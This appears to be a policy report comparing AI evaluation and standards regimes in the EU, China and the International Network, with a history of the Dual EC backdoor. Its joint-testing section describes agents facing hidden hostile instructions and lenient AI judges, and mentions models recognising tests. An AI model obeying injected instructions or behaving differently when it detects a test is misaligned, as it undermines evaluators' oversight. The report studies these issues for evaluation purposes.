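The delay changed the law. Cooley, a law firm, lists the missing standards among the reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the amendments were in force by late July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
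| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Postponement was probably better than making companies guess what "appropriate" means. But it creates an incentive to delay, because industry supplies most of the committee's experts and some of their employers gain from a later start. Nobody has shown that any member stalled on purpose.

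The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not bring the presumption of compliance that standards would. Tests of these models become outdated quickly, so a code that officials can revise is a reasonable substitute for now.

### Who writes the European standards

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards bodies' technical board took in October 2025. A draft that wins approval in the public enquiry can now skip the final formal vote. The board also asked for small groups of experts who were already active to finish the drafts. Such groups work faster, but they shut out people who lacked the time or money to take part from the start.

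Civil society made up 9% of the members of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, according to a study by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported by Euronews (2025). The standards bodies reply that technical standards need industry's knowledge. That is a good argument about test methods, but some of the committee's choices are only partly technical. For example, if face recognition software makes more errors for one ethnic group than another, engineers can measure the gap but have no special authority to decide how large a gap the public should accept.

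Outsiders cannot easily find out how the committee makes such choices. The Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants, citing personal data and copyright. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). During the inquiry, the Ombudsman had also asked whether the Commission had the expertise to review the finished standards, and whether it would replace deficient ones with its own specifications.

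The finished standards are easier to obtain than the committee minutes. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards despite their copyright, Euronews (2024) reported. Two non-profit organisations had brought the case after the Commission refused them access. The ruling helps small firms that have to comply, but readers of a standard may still not learn why the committee chose a particular threshold.

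### The €9 million evaluation contracts

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and represents the EU in the International Network of government AI institutes, buys much of its testing expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk:

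- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

The sixth contract pays for software and computing support to test AI agents. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to start by holding workshops with the AI Office to produce risk scenarios and thresholds. They then develop tests based on these and brief the Office on new models and incidents. This order should help with construct validity, because evaluators decide what harm they are looking for before they design the tests. The contracts also cover uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

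The Commission's six contracts are small. A group led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won the weapons contract, which lasts three years according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If all six last as long, the Commission is spending €3 million a year on them, compared with about £60 million a year for Britain's institute. At the cost per person that IFP calculated for the American centre, €3 million a year would pay for seven or eight people. The comparison leaves out the AI Office's own staff and the tests that developers must run at their own expense, though a regulator still needs enough expertise to notice when those tests are poor.

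The new tests will be private to the Commission, and the usual reasons for secrecy apply to them. But a developer facing a fine over a secret test will want to know what it got wrong. The Commission could publish the method and error rates and let an independent expert inspect the questions, though it would have to trust the expert to keep them secret.

Foreign organisations can take part. FAR.AI and its partner SecureBio are both American, and SecureBio had already won a contract from the US testing centre to develop similar evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). The group also includes SaferAI from France and, as a subcontractor, Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI. Shared contractors should make American and European results easier to compare, although a mistake in SecureBio's approach could affect both sets of tests.

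Some contractors had also already worked on the same policy. Technopolis Group, which won the sociotechnical work, had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. That experience is useful, but the firm may be slow to see faults in a framework it helped to build. Evaluators hired by developers have a more obvious conflict of interest, since the developers choose and pay them. The European Commission planned a workshop for July 2026 on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be.

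### Testing facilities and the French laboratory

Europe spends much more on helping companies test products than on evaluating general-purpose models. In 2023 the Commission and member states began funding four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million over five years. This comes to more than €44 million a year, roughly fifteen times the yearly cost of the evaluation contracts.

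A start-up can use the facilities to try a weeding robot in a real field, or to run diagnostic software on hospital data it could not otherwise obtain. Passing such a test does not by itself certify that a product meets the AI Act. The facilities mainly fit the productivity reading described in the first section, because they help useful products reach buyers sooner. Their five-year funding ends in December 2027, the same month the Act's first rules for high-risk systems take effect, so they will need new money just as demand for their services should grow.

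France's national measurement laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), takes part in the programme. LNE has evaluated AI software since 2008, beginning with speech and language processing, and in 2021 it introduced a certificate for companies' AI development processes. Its evaluations play the same role as NIST's search and face recognition tests, but LNE also sells certification, which NIST leaves to others. A laboratory that earns fees from a certificate has some reason to defend it after better methods appear.

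In January 2025 the French government made LNE part of its AI institute, INESIA, a partnership that also includes the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. Unlike Britain's division of work between AISI and NPL, this arrangement gives metrologists a direct role in testing advanced models and costs little to set up. However, INESIA may find it harder than AISI to build a large specialist team because its member agencies have other work to do.

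### China's metrology plans and their results

Chinese officials describe metrology more openly as a means of competition. In January 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a metrology plan for 2021 to 2035. The plan aimed for a modern national measurement system by 2025 and a place among the world's leaders by 2035, according to the government's summary, *China to further develop metrology* (2022).

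One motive in China is fear of losing access to foreign instruments. The Berlin think tank MERICS reported in *Light industry + metrology + high-tech SMEs* that 41 of the 44 Chinese cities with a metro used measuring devices from a single Austrian company. Anhui province planned to "gradually replace imports".

The origins of CIQTEK, a scientific instrument maker in Anhui, illustrate the overcharging that Robertson and Swanepoel warned of. The company grew out of a university group that tried to buy a foreign spectrometer around 2008. According to the company, the seller first asked for 6 million yuan, then raised the price to 10 million once the group had found the money. The researchers built their own, and in 2025 CIQTEK won more than 80% of the value of such instruments in Chinese public tenders. This account comes from *在合肥，看见中国计量的最小刻度* (2026), the Beijing newspaper 新京报's report on an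 official press tour. The article is good evidence that CIQTEK gained customers at home, but it does not show how much the metrology plan contributed, since the work began long before the plan.

According to the same newspaper, the market regulator said China had met all the plan's targets for 2025. The regulator was judging its own work, and the target of a "modern" measurement system is too vague for anyone to show that it was missed. Some later targets are easier to count. The British trade association BMTA reports in *China's 2030 metrology action plan* (2025) that China aims to develop more than 100 new devices and make breakthroughs in more than 50 core measurement technologies by 2030, though the results will depend on what officials accept as a breakthrough.

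Foreigners can check the record of China's National Institute of Metrology (NIM), partly because it belongs to the international arrangement for recognising calibrations. In 2017 NIM published two new measurements of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, including one made with NIST. Both contributed to the value that metrologists fixed in 2019 when they redefined the unit of temperature. At a fair in November 2026, NIM showed a drone that flies beside another drone to calibrate its navigation. It can locate the other drone to within centimetres, while earlier methods were accurate only to within metres.

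NIM's AI work has no comparable record yet. In May 2026, China's market regulator and main planning agency issued a guideline on AI metrology (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building*, 2026). Its aims cover 14 sectors and include reference datasets for training and testing (Tang, *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, 2026). The guideline also calls for research on monitoring the internal states of AI systems, which makes interpretability part of a national metrology programme.

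The agencies want AI performance to be "measurable, comparable and traceable", but AI testing still lacks a common reference. The regulator said it would build research centres and start pilot projects "in the next step", so these were still plans in June.

### How China tests AI models

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public generally has to assess its safety and file the results with the internet regulator. Under official requirements from 2024, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values". Human checkers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. To catch models that refuse too much, the requirements also cap refusals at 5% on a separate set of legitimate questions.

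The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise result. A model whose answers are acceptable 92% of the time would pass the 90% rule in about 99% of such samples, while one at 88% would pass in about 3%. But each company can write its own questions and mark its own answers, so results from different companies may not be comparable. The test also mixes product safety with political censorship, so a foreign buyer who knew only that a model had passed could not tell how much the result reflected each.

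Companies can pay an outside laboratory to do this work. Guangzhou-based GRG Metrology & Test offers model testing and help with filing, but it told investors in October that the business was still small, according to 每日经济新闻's *广电计量：已开展数据集质量评测、大模型测评与备案、具身智能质量测评等服务业务* (2026). Two research institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and CESI, also test models and help draft standards. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, an open evaluation platform whose rankings have included American models. OpenCompass resembles NIST's open tests more than the filing system does.

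In a 2024 guide, translated by the American research centre CSET, Chinese ministries set targets of more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and participation in developing more than 20 international ones. In April 2026 the national standards authority approved 16 guidance documents, the first of which covers how to grade the intelligence of AI devices. The approvals show that China's standards programme is producing documents, but not whether anyone uses them or whether the grades are meaningful.

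Qiusuo 4.0, a benchmark system launched in October 2026 and based on national AI standards, gives makers of chips and models a common set of test procedures. It covers the whole industry, from computing power to safety, with additional tests for sectors such as electricity and medicine, according to 新京报's *"求索"4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026). But three weeks after the launch, Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wrote that China's evaluation standards and methods were still not unified.

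Liu (刘, 2026) also argues in *建立以实践为标准的人工智能评价体系* that the choice of measure can steer a country's technology. Rankings that reward only capability encourage developers to build ever larger models. Liu argues that China could choose its own direction if evaluators also counted cost and computing power. Liu co-founded ModelBest, a company known for small, efficient models, and would benefit from such a change. The proposal is still sensible for buyers, since a clinic that wants help with routine cases may be better served by a cheap model than by the top-ranked one.

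### WAPI, a national standard that stayed at home

China's attempt to impose its own wireless security standard in the 2000s shows the limits of using standards for advantage. By 2001 cryptographers had published ways to break WEP, the encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment. China developed an alternative, WAPI, in which the user's device and the network's access point both prove their identity through a server. In 2003 the government announced that all wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, with a final deadline of 1 June 2004.

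Better security was a legitimate aim, but WAPI depended on a secret cipher. The government gave it only to selected Chinese companies, 11 at first and about two dozen later. A foreign manufacturer had to work with one of these companies, even if it was a competitor, and might have had to reveal technical details of its own products. The manufacturer would also have needed a separate version of its products for China, because the international engineering association IEEE was developing its own replacement for WEP, 802.11i.

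Intel said it would not meet the deadline. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to Chinese leaders to object to the rule as a trade barrier. At trade talks that April, China agreed to postpone the rule indefinitely.

China then sought international approval for WAPI and published the cipher in January 2006. Two months later, national standards bodies voted to adopt 802.11i as an international standard and rejected WAPI. China appealed without success. It tried again in 2009 but withdrew the proposal in 2011.

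The Chinese government still had some power over its home market. The first iPhones China Unicom sold, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi. Around that time, regulators began to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and the following year's iPhones had both. Foreign companies therefore added a feature to keep selling in China, but Chinese companies gained no lasting control over wireless technology elsewhere. WAPI's cipher did better once outsiders could examine it, and in 2021 it became part of an international encryption standard under the name SM4.

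A compulsory AI test would raise the same objection if foreign developers could take it only through a Chinese competitor. Tang's account of the 2026 guideline mentions no such rule, but it does mention planned measurement devices with "independent intellectual property rights". That phrase could mean anything from ordinary patents to equipment that foreign laboratories cannot copy.

### The two systems compared

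| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers pay for their own compliance. The EU and member states fund test facilities, and the Commission buys evaluations. | Developers pay for the tests they file. The state funds metrology institutes and research. |
| Who sets the measures | Standards committees with an industry majority, and the AI Office for its own tests of general-purpose models | Government agencies and their institutes, with companies on the drafting committees |
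| What is public | Standards, but not committee minutes or the AI Office's new tests | Standards and some model rankings, but not companies' full safety assessments |
| Whether foreigners can take part | Yes, including as evaluation contractors | Partly, through standards committees and open rankings |

Foreign companies have more access to standard-setting in China than they had under WAPI. In 2016 China's cybersecurity standards committee admitted Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM, and a law in force since 2020 promises foreign-owned companies in China equal participation. Membership does not guarantee influence, however. The leading American developers also do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. China is outside the International Network, so its testers have fewer chances to compare methods with Western institutes.

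Both the EU and China can require foreign companies to take their tests in exchange for access to a large market. This gives them more influence over companies than the British institute has, whether or not the tests are good. A developer that wants European customers will have to comply with the AI Act even if the standards measure the wrong thing. The number of foreign companies that comply is therefore weak evidence for the market reading. A government elsewhere choosing to rely on EU or Chinese AI tests without pressure would be better evidence.

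## International coordination of AI testing

Governments already voluntarily rely on one another's measurements of length, mass and voltage. In October 1999, metrology institutes from 38 countries agreed to recognise one another's standards and certificates. By 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) from BIPM, the bureau created by the Metre Convention. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have been trying to build similar trust in AI tests. China is not among them, although its national institute takes part in the metrology arrangement.

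### How metrology institutes check one another

*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (CIPM, 1999) describes the arrangement as a technical one among laboratory directors and "not a diplomatic treaty". It creates no legal obligations, and an institute can leave on six months' notice. Regulators do not have to accept the certificates, but the CIPM, the committee that supervises the bureau, expected governments to use the arrangement as a technical basis for trade agreements.

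The trust comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same object. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, describe the usual steps:

1. A committee of specialists appoints a pilot laboratory, which writes a protocol covering the object, the method, the schedule and the way to report uncertainty.
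2. The pilot laboratory checks that the object, called a travelling standard, is stable enough to survive the journey.
3. Each institute measures the travelling standard and reports a value with a full account of its uncertainty. The pilot laboratory repeats its own measurement along the way, in case the object has drifted.
4. The pilot laboratory combines the valid results into a reference value and calculates how far each institute is from it.
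5. The participants check the draft report, the committee reviews it, and the bureau publishes it in an open database.

An institute's degree of equivalence is its distance from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that distance. The distances can be tiny. In a comparison that ended in 2023, 19 institutes tested the sealed cells they use to reproduce the temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist, and the two cells furthest apart differed by 92 millionths of a degree.

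Key comparisons cannot cover every service that laboratories sell, so each institute also declares what it can measure and how accurately. Specialists from its own region review the claim first, then specialists from other regions. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) also requires a full review of each institute's quality system at least every five years, and reviewers may visit the laboratory.

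Comparisons also expose mistakes. In a 2006 comparison of electronic noise, one laboratory's result was far from the others, and the laboratory later traced the problem to a technical fault. In 2013 a trial comparison of instruments that measure charged particles in air showed that some laboratories had probably understated their uncertainty. Salzenstein and colleagues report that by two later comparisons many institutes had become more accurate and were stating more realistic uncertainties.

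### Comparing two AI scores

Suppose two institutes test the same AI model. One reports a score of 62 ± 5 and the other 71 ± 4, where each ± is a 95% margin. Metrologists would divide the gap by the combined uncertainty, which gives 9 / √(5² + 4²), or about 1.4. A value above 1 means the results disagree beyond their stated uncertainty, so either somebody made a mistake or at least one margin is too small.

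A reference value would give more weight to the more precise result. Weighting each score by one over the square of its margin gives 67.5, so the first institute's score is 5.5 points below the reference value and the second's is 3.5 points above it. We cannot tell from this which institute is wrong, but a score of 70 ± 4 from a third institute would suggest that the first is more likely to be.

The calculation also depends on whether "±" denotes a 95% margin or a standard error. If 5 and 4 were standard errors, the 95% margins would be about twice as wide and the ratio would be 0.7, so the two results would be compatible. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If both institutes asked the same questions, the choice of questions could not explain the gap, and the ratio of 1.4 would understate the disagreement.

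### The International Network

The US Commerce and State departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three initial subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* (Swift, 2024) reports that common test methods were a major theme of the meeting because participants wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of national rules.

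In December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably mattered too, since Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The new name also describes the members' joint work more accurately, because even their first test was meant to compare methods rather than find out whether a model was safe.

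The American government describes its participation in terms of national interest. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its testing centre wants practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The aim of countering authoritarian influence would be hard to reconcile with inviting China, although members of a technical body can cooperate for different reasons, as rival countries do in metrology.

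### The first joint test

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results for two of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
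| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

To explain the differences in mathematics scores, the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that the differences came from how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they allowed the model to write while reasoning. Publishing Singapore's original score beside the corrected one was good practice, because readers can see that such details moved a result by more than six points.

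The institutes described the corrected results as aligned, but the British and American results still differ by 1.6 points. The ± figures match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. If that is what they represent, the gap is just over the combined 95% margin of 1.5 points. All three institutes used the same benchmark, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The prompts may explain some of it, since the American and Singaporean teams included the same worked examples and the British team apparently used others.

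The reading scores differ much more. The gap between the British and American scores is almost ten times the combined margin of error. This is because the British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. All three scores could therefore be correct, but they measure different things. Britain's is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the best the model can do.

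A metrologist's stated uncertainty includes both the scatter of repeated readings and known effects such as instrument drift or room temperature. If the AI institutes had included the effect of reasonable differences in prompting, their margins of error on the reading test would have been several points wide instead of 0.3 or 0.4.

### The later tests

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint test, which members presented in Paris in February 2025. It examined whether models' safeguards hold up in languages including Cantonese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

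The United States was also not among the participants in the third and largest test, although one part of the test used software from the American testing centre. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, which examined AI agents. The part on fraud and leaks of private information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. Others included a hostile instruction hidden in material the agent had to read, and others were innocent but easy to handle carelessly.

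On average, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one passed 23%. The highest pass rates in the second test, which used conversations, were about 99%. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between languages mean little.

The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it reflects both how safe an agent is and how competent it is. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not operate the tools. Incompetence could also make a model look safe. The Canadian team found that hidden hostile instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

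Two other models acted as judges. They disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. One of the agent's tasks was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed it as harmless.

In the part on cybersecurity, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process brought almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's results, though the summary of key findings attributes the drop to the other model. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models can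 do.

Of the three exercises, the first was closest to a key comparison. In the fraud test, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes marked the results in their own languages. In the cybersecurity test, the institutes varied different settings. The members learned a good deal about method from both designs, but neither design measured how much the institutes' results would differ if they all tested the same model independently.

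### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agree that a test needs a clear purpose, that others should in principle be able to repeat it, and that evaluators should report uncertainty and explain their main findings to non-specialists.

The International Network's *Best Practice* (2026), which followed in July, gives more specific advice. It recommends that evaluators score every model by the same rules, but allows them to vary the prompts to get each model's best performance. It also recommends checking AI judges against human markers on a sample of answers, keeping full logs, and recording which company hosted the model, since the same model can have different abilities on different hosts. Each of these rules would have helped in at least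 one of the joint tests.

Another rule is to keep the questions used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final score, so that evaluators cannot tune the prompt to the test. The members suggest using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment as a starting point, which leaves fewer to score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, about 50 would remain, and the margin of error around a score of 80% would double from 5.5 points to 11. Small benchmarks may therefore have too few questions for both careful prompting and a precise result.

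The guide covers only existing automated tests, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, the areas most relevant to the dangers governments worry about. The members plan to work on agents next. They have not settled how to detect that a model recognises a test when its output does not mention this, or what an evaluator with little money should do first.

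They also disagree about how much to disclose. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of the July meeting, the Canadian institute argues for disclosing as much as possible, except for details such as test questions about weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards.

The United States influenced the guide even though it did not take part in the later joint tests. The guide builds mainly on NIST's draft for automated benchmarks, and NIST said that the February consensus reflected much of its centre's work. Nine other members accepted American ideas voluntarily, which is some of the best evidence for the market reading of competitive infrastructure, but it does not show that the guide has helped American companies sell AI. Britain and Singapore also gained influence because the guide recommends their free testing programs, Inspect and Moonshot.

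### The two arrangements compared

| | Metrology institutes | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A non-binding arrangement under a treaty | A joint mission statement, with no treaty |
| Funding | Treaty members pay for a permanent bureau, and institutes pay for their own measurements | One member coordinates, and institutes appear to pay for their own work |
| Common reference | International units and published reference values | None, though members share benchmarks, software and open models |
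| Secrecy | Results and capabilities are in an open database | Methods are public, but many tests of dangerous abilities are not |
| Rival powers | The United States and China both belong | The United States belongs, but China does not |

The metrology arrangement creates no legal obligations, so the lack of a treaty on AI testing matters less than it seems. The metrology treaty is useful mainly because it supports a bureau that keeps organising comparisons when governments change.

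Secrecy and rivalry are harder to deal with. Unlike a standard meter, a method for getting a model to help design a weapon is dangerous to share with a rival's laboratory, and companies and governments restrict access to the newest models. These are good reasons to keep some tests within a small group of allies, but they do not apply to a comparison that uses an open model and school mathematics. NIST has already measured a physical constant with China's metrology institute, and this kind of AI comparison would reveal even less. It could show whether Chinese and Western testers get the same score from the same model, which buyers in third countries would like to know.

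### Mutual recognition and a permanent office

Under full mutual recognition, a regulator in one country would accept another country's AI test without repeating it. Adopting it now would be premature. If three capable institutes can differ by nine points on an old reading benchmark for legitimate reasons, a company could take its model to whichever institute used the most favourable method.

Under the 1999 CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, a national metrology institute may sign only the first part, which recognises the results of comparisons, without agreeing to accept other institutes' certificates. AI institutes could take a similarly limited first step by testing one frozen open model every year under a common protocol and publishing how far each institute's result is from the reference value.

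Participants would have to submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. In the 2024 test, the experts met weekly during the work, which helped them find faults but hid how much they would normally disagree. The pilot laboratory would also need to send an exact copy of the model with a few check questions, because some hosts compress models to save money, and compression can change the answers.

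A permanent secretariat could look after the protocol, the frozen models and the past results. Britain is coordinator for 2026, and its successor might have other priorities. A secretariat of ten people would cost about $4.6 million a year at the rate IFP calculated for the American centre, which is little compared with the British institute's budget. The danger is that, without regular comparisons to run, it would mostly produce more guidance. The bureau near Paris had regular work because it looked after a metre bar and compared national copies with it. The members should therefore commit to the comparisons before they hire the staff.

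### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global deal on AI, and presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He wants international agreement before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

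On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office set out four aims for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

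The first and third aims depend heavily on measurement. A government cannot tell whether people could step in unless somebody has tested whether they can. Two experts who use different methods may also reach different conclusions about the same developer.

The G20 would bring in China, India, Brazil and other countries that are not in the Network. But Singapore and Kenya are not in the G20, and Singapore led much of the joint testing. Britain can and should invite both as guests, because few governments have as much experience comparing AI tests as Singapore's.

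Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The title refers to a "coalition of the willing", and an agreement among fewer countries may be more likely. A smaller agreement would be easier to negotiate but would probably leave out some of the countries whose participation would add most to the Network.

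G20 agreements are not usually legally binding, but a compact on AI testing could still work. The metrology arrangement is not binding either. Metrology institutes comply because their customers want certificates that are accepted abroad, and because anyone can look up a poor result in the database. A compact that contained only principles would provide neither incentive.

A political agreement can come before the technical work. Critics could object that Burnham has the order backwards, since metrologists compared standards for more than a century before they agreed to recognise one another's certificates. But governments signed the Metre Convention before the new metre bars existed, and it lasted partly because it created a bureau to make and compare them. The Manchester Compact could do something similar by committing every G20 country with an AI testing institute to a public comparison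 each year. AISI could include that commitment in the draft standards it has promised to publish before the G20 meets in Miami.

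## How security interests damaged trust in earlier standards

An international comparison of AI tests would only be useful if governments trusted the institutes taking part, and some of those institutes work closely with security agencies. NIST has had this problem with encryption for decades. In 2006 it adopted a method for generating random numbers from the National Security Agency, which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The method almost certainly contained a back door. By the time NIST withdrew it, cryptographers had begun to doubt NIST's other standards.

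### How the back door worked

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess. Computers collect only a little true randomness, so software stretches it into many numbers with a fixed calculation, called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the later numbers, including any used as keys.

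The NSA's generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added by a special rule. From a state s, the generator adds Q to itself s times to get the output, sQ, and adds P to itself s times to get the next state, sP. Working backwards from the output to s would take an ordinary computer far too long. But anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the output point by d to get the next state, because d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

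The same trick works with small numbers. Suppose the public constants are 5 and 10, and the generator keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. Whoever chose the constants knows that 10 is the remainder of 5³. When they see the output 17, they cube it to get 4,913, whose remainder is 14. That is the generator's next secret state, so they can predict every later output.

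Anyone could find that 3 by trial and error, but finding d for the real constants is practically impossible, except for someone who made Q by multiplying P by a secret number and can easily work out d from it. Dual EC also discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker who knows d can recover them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

### Ten years of warnings

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history of the Dual EC method for generating random numbers, partly from emails that NIST released under freedom of information law. In 2003 the international standards body ISO had a draft standard for random number generation that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement. Two years later, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

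In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator, came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key is the secret that opens the back door. Johnson added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had rejected that method and told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

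Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a patent application in January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the American standards committee that year. In early 2006, cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands found a separate fault, a measurable bias in the output. The obvious remedy, discarding more bits from each output, would also have closed the back door, since every extra missing bit doubles the attacker's work. Discarding 128 bits, for example, would have left an attacker about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try.

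NIST published Dual EC unchanged in June 2006 as one of four approved random number generators. Users could create their own constants, but NIST advised against it and would not certify products that used them. A revision in March 2007 added a step to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the generator's internal state. That step also made the back door work in cases where it would have failed in the 2006 version.

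Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the back door at a large cryptography conference that August. When the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the problem, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and left Dual EC in place.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guidance in April 2014.

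More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, though many probably never used it. The version in OpenSSL, a popular free encryption library, failed its self-test every time. To find out how serious the back door was, Bernstein and colleagues, with other researchers, replaced the constants in several products with their own and attacked them. They broke an encrypted web connection in under three seconds when it used one version of RSA's software, and in about three hours in the hardest case they timed for Microsoft's.

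The case that Dual EC contained a deliberate back door is very strong but circumstantial, because nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept the secret number for the original constants. Richard George, a former technical director on the agency's defensive side, said the NSA had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. His account does not explain the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson.

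### The 2014 review

NIST asked seven outside experts to examine its work on encryption. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published their individual reports in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* in July 2014. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff, and it accepted the NSA's statement that the bias needed no correction.

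NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether Dual EC contained a back door, when they should have asked whether NIST should standardise any method that might contain one. Felten added that standardising Dual EC would have been wrong even if the NSA had been entirely honest, because the mere possibility of a back door discouraged people from using the standard.

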